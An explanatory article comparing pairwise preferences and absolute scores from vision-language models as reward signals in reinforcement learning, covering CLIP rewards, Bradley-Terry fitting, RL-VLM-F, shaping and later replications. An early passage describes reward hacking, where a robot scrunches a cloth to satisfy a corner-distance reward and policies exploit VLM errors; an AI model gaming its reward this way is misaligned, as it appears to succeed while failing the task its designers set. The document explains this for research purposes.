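# Pairwise preferences or absolute scores: using vision-language models as a source of reward

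## How a vision-language model supplies a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and returns text or a similarity value. It can supply the reward by taking a picture of the scene and a sentence describing the goal, and its output becomes the number the agent learns from. Researchers have tried this mostly on simulated and real robots and in games such as Minecraft. Some ask the VLM which of two images better meets the goal, while others ask it to score each image alone. Still others think the choice of question matters less than how the answer is used in training.

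### The learning problem

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of joint angles, and takes an action, such as moving a gripper two centimetres to the left. The environment changes in response and the agent receives a reward. Training adjusts the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, to maximise the return. The return is the sum of all the rewards in an attempt, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after fifty steps adds about 0.61 to the return.

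Someone has to define the reward, and this is harder for some tasks than for others. For balancing a pole on a cart, the pole's angle is enough. Folding a cloth is much harder because, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL-VLM-F*, a formula has to track many separate points on the cloth, and those points can change from one fold to the next. A simpler option is to give a reward of 1 for a finished fold and 0 for everything else. But as Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, every failed attempt then earns the same reward, so the agent has no guidance until it first succeeds by chance.

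A formula that only partly captures the task carries a different risk. Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for bringing two opposite corners of a cloth together. The robot may learn to scrunch the cloth into a ball, which earns a high reward because the corners touch, even though the cloth isn't folded. This is called reward hacking, when a policy earns high reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. Replacing the formula with a VLM removes the formula's errors, but the VLM makes its own, and a policy can exploit those too.

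### Contrastive and generative models

A contrastive VLM converts an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, that lie close together when the sentence fits the image. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which has one encoder for images and another for text. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes its training. The encoders process a batch of images with their captions, and the loss falls when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images.

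Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used that similarity as the reward with no further training of CLIP. Write I for the embedding of the current image and T for the embedding of the task sentence. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors keeps the result between −1 and 1. With toy embeddings T = (1, 0) and I = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the reward is 0.6. A task description can be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and the text encoder processes it only once, so scoring each new image is fast. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, report about 5 milliseconds per frame for a CLIP reward, against about 2 seconds for methods in which a VLM first writes a caption.

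A generative VLM, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4V, takes one or more images with a question and replies in text. It can compare two images or score a single image from 0 to 1, so it is more flexible than CLIP, which can only return a similarity. A short program must then convert the VLM's reply into a label. For example, Müller and Kudenko prompt the VLM to list what two images have in common, then describe how they differ with respect to the goal, and finally give a fixed phrase containing 0, 1 or −1. A 0 or 1 identifies the better image, and −1 indicates no preference.

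### From answers to a reward model

Generative models can be too slow to query at every training step. At 2 seconds per image, computing the rewards for a million steps would take about 23 days. Many methods therefore query the VLM about a small sample of images and use its answers to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict a reward from an observation. This is called distillation. The reward model is fast enough to run at every step.

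The pairwise version of this method began with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward model to the choices. They trained the policy on that model's predictions while continuing to collect comparisons. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips. Later pairwise methods keep most of this procedure but replace the human with a VLM.

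A preference is a choice and a reward is a number, so fitting one to the other takes a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the reward model predicts for images A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

For clips, r is the sum of the predicted rewards over the frames. The second form of the equation shows that the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding ten to both rewards changes none of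 these figures, so the comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point, which matters in training.

Fitting means choosing the network's parameters to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the labelled pairs:

Loss = −Σ log P(chosen image preferred to rejected image)

In the example, if the VLM chose A, the pair adds −ln 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss. If it chose B, the pair adds −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and fitting pushes r(B) up and r(A) down. Implementations differ in how they treat doubtful answers. Wang and colleagues discard abstentions. Christiano and colleagues counted a declared tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two rewards together, and dropped only the pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed that a person answers at random one time in ten. This caps the predicted probability at 0.95, so a single mistake on an obvious pair adds less to the loss.

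Scores need no such rule, because they are already numbers. If the VLM gave image i the score yᵢ, the reward model can fit it by squared error, averaged over n images:

Loss = (1/n) Σ (r(image i) − yᵢ)²

If the network predicts 0.5 for an image that the VLM scored at 0.8, the squared error is 0.09. If it predicts 0.7, the error is 0.01. When the VLM gives two nearly identical images 0.6 and 0.8, the network minimizes its error by predicting about 0.7 for both. Unlike a reward fitted to comparisons, a reward fitted to scores has the same scale as the VLM's scores, including the zero point. A rating is an absolute score limited to a few ordered classes, such as bad, average and good, and it requires a loss over classes instead of squared error.

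Christiano and colleagues compared fitting a reward model to comparisons with fitting it to true reward totals by squared error. They replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward, so neither kind of label contained mistakes. On the simulated robots, fitting comparisons still worked much better. They attribute this to the scale of the rewards, which varied a great deal and made the totals hard to predict. On Atari games, where they clipped the rewards so that in effect only the sign counted, neither approach was consistently better. Some of the advantage of comparisons can therefore come from an easier fitting problem rather than from how well the annotator answers.

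### Three separate choices

Anyone who builds a reward from a VLM has to decide what to ask it, whether to distil its answers, and how to use the result in training. Papers often change more than one of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change produced a gain.

A VLM can be asked which of two images or clips better meets the goal (a pairwise preference) or asked to give a number to one image or clip on its own (an absolute score). A clip can cover a whole robot episode, as in *RoboReward* (2026), which works with VLMs that give one reward at the end of the episode. The VLM's answers can then be distilled into a separate reward model or given directly to the agent as reward.

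A vision-language model's estimate of progress can enter training as a state reward or a transition reward. A state reward depends only on the current observation. If a robot is opening a drawer and its progress is scored from 0 to 1, it receives 0.9 at every step while the drawer is 90% open. A transition reward depends on the change from an earlier observation, so the robot receives 0.2 for moving the drawer from 70% to 90% open, nothing for holding it still, and −0.2 for letting it slide back to 70%.

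A shaping term is an addition to a task reward that already exists, such as 1 for success. The simplest form, which appears in *MARVL* (2026), adds the VLM's reward to the task reward with a weight ρ:

r = r(task) + ρ · r(VLM)

An addition like this can change which policy is best, since a large enough bonus for looking nearly finished may outweigh finishing. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem. It takes a potential Φ, an estimate of how good a state is, and adds the discounted change in that potential as the agent moves from state s to state s′:

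F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the shaping rewards are summed over an episode with the usual discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If the potential of every final state is zero, the shaping adds −Φ(first state) to the return whatever the agent does. It therefore cannot give a worse policy a higher return than a better one, however poor the estimate Φ is. Müller and Kudenko build on this result, a theorem from 1999.

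Published methods exist for most of the combinations. Some process images singly and use the result directly. Of these, Rocamonde and colleagues use the cosine as a state reward. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a CLIP reward based on change, which is the dot product of two differences. The first is the current image's embedding minus that of the episode's first image, and the second is the wanted instruction's embedding minus that of the opposite instruction ("close microwave"). Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward-Zero*, turn a CLIP similarity into a potential and add the resulting signal to a hand-written reward. They also include a bonus near completion, which the 1999 theorem does not cover because it is not a difference of potentials.

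*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distils scores by fitting a reward model to ratings of single trajectories, which are recorded stretches of behaviour. The reward model's output then serves as the state reward.

Researchers who use pairs directly mostly do so with VLMs trained further on robot video. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give their model two images and the task description. The model returns a signed number for how much further along the task is in the second image than in the first, and this number is the transition reward. Unlike a bare preference, it also gives the size of the difference. The training labels are based on elapsed time. In a successful demonstration of 100 frames,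 for example, the step from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the 80 frames that remained, so its label is 0.5.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, train a similar model but compare the current image with the previous image, the start image and the goal image. They average the three resulting estimates of progress to get a potential for reward shaping. The comparison with the start image is the closest that direct pairwise use comes to a state reward, because the start is fixed and only the current image varies. Its successor, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026), keeps the pairwise question and adds a record of what the robot has done so far.

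Three methods collect pairwise preferences from a general-purpose VLM and fit a reward to them with the Bradley-Terry loss, but they differ in what they do next. Wang and colleagues use the fitted reward directly as a state reward. Müller and Kudenko map it into a bounded range and use it as a potential. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to compare the current observation with one from a few steps earlier. The reward is +1 for progress and −1 for regress if the network is confident and its result is the same with the images in either order, and 0 otherwise. The full method combines this transition reward with a state reward fitted to the same labels.

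| | State reward | Transition reward | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single item, direct use | Rocamonde and colleagues | *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* | Zhang and colleagues, *Reward-Zero* |
| Single item, distilled | Luu and colleagues | – | – |
| Pair, direct use | Nearest case: the start-image comparison of Tan and colleagues | Zhai and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
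| Pair, distilled | Wang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Müller and Kudenko |

The two empty cells represent technically feasible combinations. A reward model fitted to scores could serve as a potential just as well as one fitted to preferences.

Some methods fit more than one row. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) scores each image separately with CLIP, adds up the scores over each clip, and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. It then fits a reward model to these labels with the Bradley-Terry model, and sends some of the uncertain pairs to people. Despite its name and its pairwise loss, the method never shows its VLM two clips together. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on both progress labels for single frames and comparisons between whole trajectories. At run time, this model can score a single video.

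### Two words to distrust

Papers in this literature use "absolute" and "relative" differently. Luu and colleagues use the terms for what the vision-language model is asked to judge, so a rating of one trajectory is absolute and a preference between two is relative. Chen and colleagues use them for how the result enters training. They call a state reward absolute and a transition reward relative, although they derive both from pairwise preferences. *RL-VLM-F* therefore counts as relative in the first paper and is labeled "absolute reward" in the second.

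Some papers use "absolute" and "relative" in other senses. In *Robometer*, absolute progress is a label between 0 and 1 that marks how far through a demonstration a frame comes. The system in *Event2Reward* (2026) learns an absolute distance in time to the end of the task and a relative displacement between two moments. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that methods described in similar terms often solve different problems, and they sort methods by what the model receives and what it returns. Someone who claims that relative rewards beat absolute ones may therefore be comparing two questions put to the VLM or two uses of the same answers, and evidence about one comparison doesn't support a claim about the other.

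## The case for asking which of two images is better

Wang and colleagues made the case for pairwise questions in 2024 with RL-VLM-F, a method that several later ones build on. They argue that the scores a VLM gives to single images are noisy and inconsistent, and that its choices between two images are more dependable and fit a theory of preference learning that researchers had already developed with human judges. The claims about VLMs need different kinds of evidence from the claim about the theory.

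### Comparing and scoring

A person scoring a picture of a half-open drawer from 0 to 1 has to decide what 0.5 means and apply that decision to every later picture. To compare two pictures, they only have to judge which drawer is further open. Consistent scoring is even harder for a VLM that answers each query separately, because it has no record of its earlier scores. Suppose its scores are 0.2 lower in some calls than in others. A drawer that is 60% open might get 0.4 in a low-scoring call, while one that is 50% open gets 0.5 in a normal call, so the two would be ranked in the wrong order. If both images are in the same call, the shift affects both and their order stays the same.

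This is plausible, but Wang and colleagues give little direct evidence for it and cite no psychological experiment. Their intuition, which they repeat in their ICML summary, is that a VLM, like a person, will struggle to compare two similar images and do better with two that clearly differ. Their accuracy measurements support this, but only show that some comparisons are easier than others. Scores could follow the same pattern, with obvious successes and failures easy to score and everything in between hard. When they discuss the effort required of human judges, they say that comparisons are easier to collect than demonstrations of the task, not that they are easier to collect than scores.

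The sources they cite for the noise in raw scores also cover only part of the claim. Rocamonde and colleagues and the work on RoboCLIP, which uses the similarity between a video and a sentence, both study scores computed from embeddings. A generative VLM asked for a number might do better or worse than cosine similarity, so the evidence on that point has to come from their own experiment.

### What the theory adds

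A comparison cancels whatever the two items have in common. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a theoretical paper on when pairwise losses help, tests this with a synthetic reward made of two parts:

r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x)

Here x is the situation and a is the action. The part f determines which action is best, and b is a nuisance that depends on the situation alone. For two actions in the same situation, the nuisance drops out:

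r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) = f(x, a₁) − f(x, a₂)

In the test, f is linear, so a linear model can fit the differences however large b is, but it can fit the values themselves only if b is zero. A VLM's harshness in a particular call would correspond to b.

Fitting a model to differences produces this cancellation, but the model learns only from the comparisons it gets. *Pointwise or Pairwise* finds that it can perform worse when the data rarely compare the actions that matter. If an agent never opens the drawer, for example, its data contain no pairs with an open drawer, and more comparisons between closed drawers won't make up for that.

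*Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a reward predictor on pairs with a logistic loss. It argues that the order of rewards matters more than their absolute scale, because multiplying every reward by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change the best policy. A pairwise loss also accepts any label that gives an order, such as a success flag or the order of frames in a demonstration.

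This is right about scale, but the order of the states alone does not determine which policy is best. If three final states have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, a safe policy that always reaches the middle state earns 0.6. A risky policy that reaches the best state half the time and the worst state otherwise averages 0.5, so the safe policy is better. Squaring the rewards keeps the states in the same order, but the safe policy then earns 0.36 while the risky one still averages 0.5, so the risky policy is better.

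The sizes of the gaps therefore matter, but the Bradley-Terry model can recover them only from inconsistent answers. If a VLM prefers A to B every time, the gap could be 3 or 30. Human judges contradict themselves often enough to reveal its size, but if a VLM always gives the same answer to the same pair, the estimated gap depends on the other pairs in the data and on how smoothly the network's output varies from one image to the next.

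### How RL-VLM-F works

RL-VLM-F needs a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and alternates between training the policy and training the reward model. Both start out random. One cycle goes like this:

1. The agent acts under its current policy. Its transitions go into a replay buffer, which is a store of past experience for the policy to learn from, and the camera images go into a separate buffer.
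2. After a set number of steps, the program draws random pairs of images from the image buffer. They come from the agent's own attempts, so the comparisons change as the policy improves.
3. The VLM gets each pair with three questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, and whether they differ in terms of achieving the goal. It answers in free text.
4. A second prompt repeats the questions with the VLM's answers and asks for a label: 0 or 1 for the better image, or −1 if there is no difference or the text is unsure. This prompt contains no images, so a plain language model could handle it, but Wang and colleagues used the same VLM for simplicity.
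5. The program drops the −1 pairs, adds the others to all the labels so far, and fits the reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss.
6. The updated reward model recalculates the reward of every transition in the replay buffer. Without this step, the policy would learn from a mixture of rewards from old and new versions of the model.
7. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reuse old experience, updates the policy. Then the cycle starts again.

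The reward model is an ensemble of three image networks. Each ends in a tanh function, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The rewards of two images can therefore differ by at most 2, which limits the probability the model can give to a preference to about 0.88. A wrong label can then add at most about 2.1 (−ln 0.12) to the loss. Christiano and colleagues got similar protection by assuming that people sometimes answer at random.

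Only the reward model uses images. The policy receives exact measurements from the simulator, such as the positions of the gripper and the objects. RL-VLM-F therefore removes the need for these measurements in writing a reward, but the experiments still rely on them for control.

### Seven tasks and a scoring baseline

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a classic balancing problem, three simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, and three tasks with cloth, rope and water from the SoftGym benchmark. They ran each method with five random seeds.

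| Task | Goal | Pairs per round | Steps between rounds | Maximum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Open Drawer | Pull out a drawer | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Soccer | Push a ball into a goal | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | Sweep a cube into a hole | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Fold Cloth | Fold a cloth along its diagonal | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
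| Straighten Rope | Straighten a rope | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Pass Water | Move a glass of water to a target without spilling | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |

Wang and colleagues used Gemini-Pro to label the pairs for every task except Fold Cloth, where it did poorly. They switched to GPT-4V for that task and labelled only 500 pairs because of OpenAI's usage quota.

The most relevant baseline here is VLM Score. It uses the same VLM, goal description and network architecture as RL-VLM-F, and makes the same number of queries at the same intervals. It also keeps the two prompts, one for analysis and one for the answer. But each query has a single image, and the VLM replies with a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the goal is achieved. The reward model is then trained to fit these numbers by squared error. The other baselines were CLIP similarity, similarity from a newer image-text model called BLIP-2,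 and the text version of RoboCLIP, which was run only on the MetaWorld tasks. As a reference, RL-VLM-F was also trained on preferences calculated from each benchmark's own reward function. In theory, this shows the best result pairwise labels could give.

RL-VLM-F beat every baseline on all seven tasks, and it matched or beat the reference on all but Fold Cloth. Agents trained on the CLIP and BLIP-2 rewards solved only CartPole. On Straighten Rope, RL-VLM-F was the only VLM-based method that got the rope fully straight. On Pass Water, the baselines either left the glass where it was or spilled a lot of the water.

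The win over VLM Score is the best evidence in the paper for pairwise questions, because both methods distil the answers and use the result as a state reward. But the methods differ in more than the question they ask. The number of queries is fixed, and each pairwise query covers two images, so RL-VLM-F could learn from up to twice as many images. It also uses a different loss. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the question, the experiment would need a third version, which it lacks, that asks for scores and turns them into preferences before fitting, as Ghosh and colleagues do with CLIP. If that version did as well as RL-VLM-F, the improvement would be due to the loss.

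### Why the drawer's reward stayed at zero

The choice of loss probably mattered a great deal on Open Drawer. Wang and colleagues plotted the reward that each model gave at every step of a demonstration in which an expert policy opens the drawer. The VLM Score reward was 0 throughout, even with the drawer fully open. They think this is probably because the VLM had scored most of the training images at 0.

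For example, suppose the VLM gives 0 to 95 images out of 100 and 0.6 to the other five. A network that outputs 0 for every image has a mean squared error of only 0.05 × 0.36, or 0.018, so learning to recognise the five better images improves the fit very little. A reward of 0 everywhere also doesn't train the agent to pull the handle, so it produces more images of closed drawers, which add more zeros to the training data.

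This shortcut doesn't work with pairs. A network that gives every image the same output assigns every preference a probability of 0.5, so each labelled pair adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the loss. That is no better than guessing, and the network can improve only by telling the images apart.

Luu and colleagues ran into the same problem with ratings. Early in training, nearly all of their ratings were "bad", and the reward model tended to predict "bad" for everything. They point out that comparisons are less prone to this because each one has a winner and a loser. But they kept ratings and fixed the problem by putting every rating class into each training batch and giving the rarer classes more weight. VLM Score had no such correction, so its failure on the drawer is stronger evidence against fitting lopsided scores by plain squared error than against asking for scores.

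Asking for an absolute score may be part of the problem. If a VLM scores a drawer at 0 both when it is closed and when it is open by a finger's width, the score misses a difference that comparing the two images might have revealed. Early in training, the agent often produces only small differences like this.

### Asking for an analysis first

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the separate analysis step helped. On four tasks (Open Drawer, Soccer, Sweep Into and Straighten Rope), they replaced the two prompts with one that contained the same questions but asked for the label straight away. Performance fell on three of the four, though the separate step doubles the number of calls. Müller and Kudenko later combined the analysis and the label in a single call, accepting that the labels might be less accurate in exchange for fewer calls.

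The gain may not be general. In a broader study, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) removed the step-by-step reasoning from their preference prompts and found no statistically significant difference. They note that such reasoning mainly helps with mathematical and symbolic problems, and they see judging an agent's progress as closer to common sense. The two studies used different models and prompts, so both results could be right.

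### Sweep Into

The most surprising result came from Sweep Into. The policy trained on the VLM's preferences did better there than the one trained on preferences from the benchmark's own reward, even though the benchmark's labels were supposed to be the upper limit.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's reward was at fault. It includes a term for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into a hole and wasn't mentioned in the VLM's prompt. If one image shows the cube in the gripper 20 centimetres from the hole and another shows it loose on the table 15 centimetres away, a reward with a large enough grasping term ranks the first image higher, although the second is closer to success.

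If this explanation is correct, the result supports replacing a hand-written formula with a plain description of the goal. It isn't evidence for comparisons over scores, since both sets of labels were pairwise. The description was also not entirely plain, but close to a reward function in words. Wang and colleagues told the VLM that the goal was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", so someone had already worked out that distance was the right measure. For the CLIP baseline, the description was simply that the green cube is in the hole.

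### What made the tasks easier

Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the MetaWorld images for RL-VLM-F and VLM Score to focus the VLM on the object. This is easy in a simulator. On a real robot, they suggest, software could paint the arm out of each image, but the method would then depend on that software too. Hiding the arm also only makes sense for tasks where only the object's position matters, because the image no longer shows whether the robot is about to knock something over.

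They also changed MetaWorld so that the gripper starts near the object and the camera has the object near the centre of the picture. The SoftGym tasks are simpler than they sound, too. The grippers already hold both ends of the rope, the policy for the cloth only chooses where to put down a corner it already holds, and the glass of water moves along a single line. Nearly all of this applied to VLM Score as well, so it doesn't explain why comparisons did better. But it does limit how far the results apply to messier scenes, longer tasks or a robot that has to find the object first.

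Along the expert demonstrations, the reward from RL-VLM-F followed true progress more closely than the reward from VLM Score, but it was noisy and had many local minima, where the reward dips and then recovers although the robot is steadily getting closer to the goal. A dip gives the agent a reason to stop just before it. If the reward is 0.7 now, 0.5 for the next few steps and 0.9 after that, an agent that hasn't yet discovered the 0.9 does best to stay where it is. On Open Drawer and Soccer, the reward was highest where progress was greatest. On Sweep Into it was not, yet this was the task where the policy beat the reference.

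The VLMs are also old. Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V both date from 2023, so their performance is not a reliable estimate of how well a current model would score or compare images. A better VLM might give much steadier scores, but it might also give better comparisons, so the gap between the two methods could widen or narrow.

### What later replications found

Two groups have since rerun RL-VLM-F as a baseline for their own methods. Luu and colleagues used the original code with a newer VLM, Gemini-1.5-Pro. Their results were similar to the original on Sweep Into and Open Drawer but lower on Soccer. They allowed at most 10,000 queries per task, half the original maximum, which may explain some of the drop. They also found that CLIP and RoboCLIP did better than Wang and colleagues had reported. In their main comparison, RL-VLM-F did about as well as their rating-based method on Open Drawer and worse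 on the other tasks.

Chen and colleagues ran six of the seven original tasks, leaving out the cloth, and RL-VLM-F had a success rate of 100% on all of them. So did a bare success-or-failure reward from the simulator. CLIP similarity, which had originally solved only CartPole, also reached 100% on Straighten Rope and Soccer and 67% on Sweep Into, but only 33% on the drawer task and 0% on the water task. These tasks can therefore still reveal a bad reward, but they no longer distinguish a good one from an adequate one.

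Chen and colleagues also measured success generously. For each of three seeds, they took the best saved version of the policy and ran it for five episodes. If a noisy reward leads a policy to succeed and later get worse, this measure counts only the success.

Results were much weaker in Minecraft, where RL-VLM-F succeeded 53% of the time at fighting a spider, 50% at milking a cow, 47% at shearing a sheep and 29% at hunting a cow. CLIP did slightly better on the spider, at 59%, but three seeds are too few to make much of the difference. Chen and colleagues blame the weak results on the state reward rather than the pairwise question, since their own method starts from the same kind of labels and does better. Müller and Kudenko similarly argue that RL-VLM-F needs accurate labels because it uses the fitted reward as the whole objective, and that this becomes a problem with small, cheap VLMs.

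*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) keeps the two prompts but gives the VLM two short sequences instead of two single images. Each sequence consists of the first, middle and last frames of a stretch of behaviour, on the grounds that one frame captures too little of what the agent is doing. The policy then learns directly from the preferences, without a reward model.

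### A comparison of four reward sources

The broadest support for preferences comes from Klissarov and colleagues. They compared four ways of getting a reward from a language model or VLM, with ten seeds for each and no reward from the environment during training:

- The model says which of two observations shows more progress, or that neither does, and a reward model learns from these preferences.
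- The model gives each observation a number, which goes directly to the agent as its reward. The published prompts ask for a number from 0 to 5.
- The model writes a program that computes the reward.
- The reward is an embedding similarity, as in the CLIP method.

The tests covered four domains. MiniWob-Hard consists of small tasks on web pages, Wordle is the word-guessing game, and NetHack is a long and complicated dungeon game. The fourth, MetaWorld, used the same three tasks as Wang and colleagues. The language model Llama 3 received text observations from the first three domains, and a small VLM called PaliGemma received images from MetaWorld.

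Preferences were the only source that gave useful rewards in all four domains. Direct scores did almost as well on MiniWob-Hard, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell far behind on NetHack. Embeddings did worst overall. Programs did well only if the model writing them had extra help. On MetaWorld, rewards from a program GPT-4o wrote from images led to 79% success when the prompt included an expert demonstration and 0% without one, while preferences from the much smaller PaliGemma led to 72%. Averaged over the four domains, agents trained on preferences scored 89.9 out of 100, against 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. The preference average includes MetaWorld results obtained after further training of PaliGemma.

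Klissarov and colleagues also looked at why the fitted reward helps. In a small grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The reward model gave credit for picking up the key and opening the door, neither of which is the goal, and the agent learned in a fraction of the time it needed with a single reward at the end. In Wordle, the fitted reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal policy, meaning the return the policy can expect from each state. This makes sense because a model that picks the observation showing more progress towards the goal is in effect estimating how well the agent is likely to do from there.

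In Klissarov and colleagues' experiments on Sweep Into, preferences from the unmodified PaliGemma led to a success rate of 15%. They think contradictory and inconsistent preferences are the main reason for such failures, so the inconsistency that Wang and colleagues found in scores can affect comparisons as well. Further training PaliGemma on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o brought a large improvement. In one NetHack experiment, performance collapsed when they collected all the preferences in advance instead of gathering new ones as the policy changed. This supports RL-VLM-F's approach of repeatedly sampling from the agent's latest experience.

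However, this study is a weaker test of pairwise questions against scores than the one by Wang and colleagues. The agent received the scores directly, whereas the preferences were used to train a reward model, which averages out some of the noise. The gap on NetHack could therefore come from the type of question, the reward model or both. The study did not include a method like VLM Score, which trains a reward model on scores.

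Three of the four domains also contain no images. In the fourth, the "preference" prompt presents one image with the question of whether it satisfies the task, then presents the other with the same question. It doesn't request a comparison, though the second answer can draw on the first because both questions are in one prompt. The MetaWorld result is therefore evidence for fitting a reward to pairs, but provides little evidence on whether a VLM should be asked to choose between two images.

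## The case for scoring each image or trajectory alone

The VLM Score baseline, which failed on the drawer task, is a weak version of scoring. The main arguments for stronger versions are that a score takes one image instead of two, puts every image on the same scale, and never requires a choice between two equally good images.

### Rewards straight from CLIP

The simplest score is the CLIP similarity between an image and the task sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues used it in 2023 to teach a simulated humanoid robot eight poses, each described by one sentence. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of the time steps. The robot always succeeded at kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64% of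 attempts, and never at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or even impossible. They also think CLIP fails to distinguish the other two poses from ordinary standing, which looks very similar. Comparing images wouldn't help CLIP tell them apart, because poses with nearly the same embedding have nearly the same similarity to the sentence, whether a method uses those similarities as scores or to rank the images.

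This method is attractive because it requires neither collecting labels nor training a reward model. The reward for a given image also never changes, so unlike in RL-VLM-F, stored rewards don't need to be recalculated.

However, success depended heavily on the CLIP model and on how the simulation looked. The robot's success rate at kneeling was 100% with the largest public CLIP model and 0% with three smaller ones. The reward improved gradually with model size, so a modest improvement in the reward can separate complete failure from complete success. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the largest model reached only 36%. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and also improving the camera angle raised it to 100%.

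Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove the parts of an image's embedding that have nothing to do with the task. They added a baseline sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", to the goal sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". Write s, b and g for the embeddings of the image, the baseline and the goal, all scaled to length 1, and L for the line through b and g. The reward is then

r = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

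With α = 0, the reward is the plain cosine. With α = 1, it depends only on how far the image lies along the line from baseline to goal. Most values in between gave a better reward than either extreme, and smaller models benefited most. The results for the eight poses used α = 0.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but direct scoring has continued with generative models. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from the probabilities a VLM assigns to tokens, or pieces of text, and needs no training on the task. It tracked progress across a benchmark of 130 real-world manipulation tasks. *RoboReward* trains a VLM to score a whole episode from 1 to 5. In two tasks on a real robot arm, its scores produced much better policies than scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, and closed much of the gap to human rewards. Both models gave scores, so this is evidence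 that a better scorer makes a better reward, but not that scoring works better than comparing.

### Objections to pairs

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue for ratings from human judges. They object that a preference gives only one bit of information and leaves out how much better the winner is. A preference also doesn't let the judge say that one clip is better but both are bad. A method that learns only from preferences therefore can't measure how close its policy is to what the person wants.

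Luu and colleagues extended this case to VLMs with a method called ERL-VLM. They point out that comparisons roughly double the material the VLM has to process, making queries slower and more expensive, especially with long trajectories. They also say that when both trajectories succeed or both fail, the VLM often reports a difference that isn't there. RL-VLM-F lets the VLM abstain but discards those pairs, so the queries produce no training data. A rating can be used for training even when the image is one of many failures.

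### From ratings to a reward

ERL-VLM keeps most of the RL-VLM-F procedure, including the two prompts, but the VLM rates one image or short trajectory at a time. A reward model predicts a reward for each step, and the sum of these rewards is the trajectory's predicted return. The method converts this return into a rating using a formula from White and colleagues.

It first rescales the returns so that the lowest in the training batch is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled return R, and let class i run from boundary Bᵢ to boundary Bᵢ₊₁. Then

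P(class i) = exp[−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−k(R − Bⱼ)(R − Bⱼ₊₁)]

If R lies between the two boundaries of a class, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and the class gets a high probability. If R lies outside them, the exponent is negative. The constant k sets how sharply the probabilities change.

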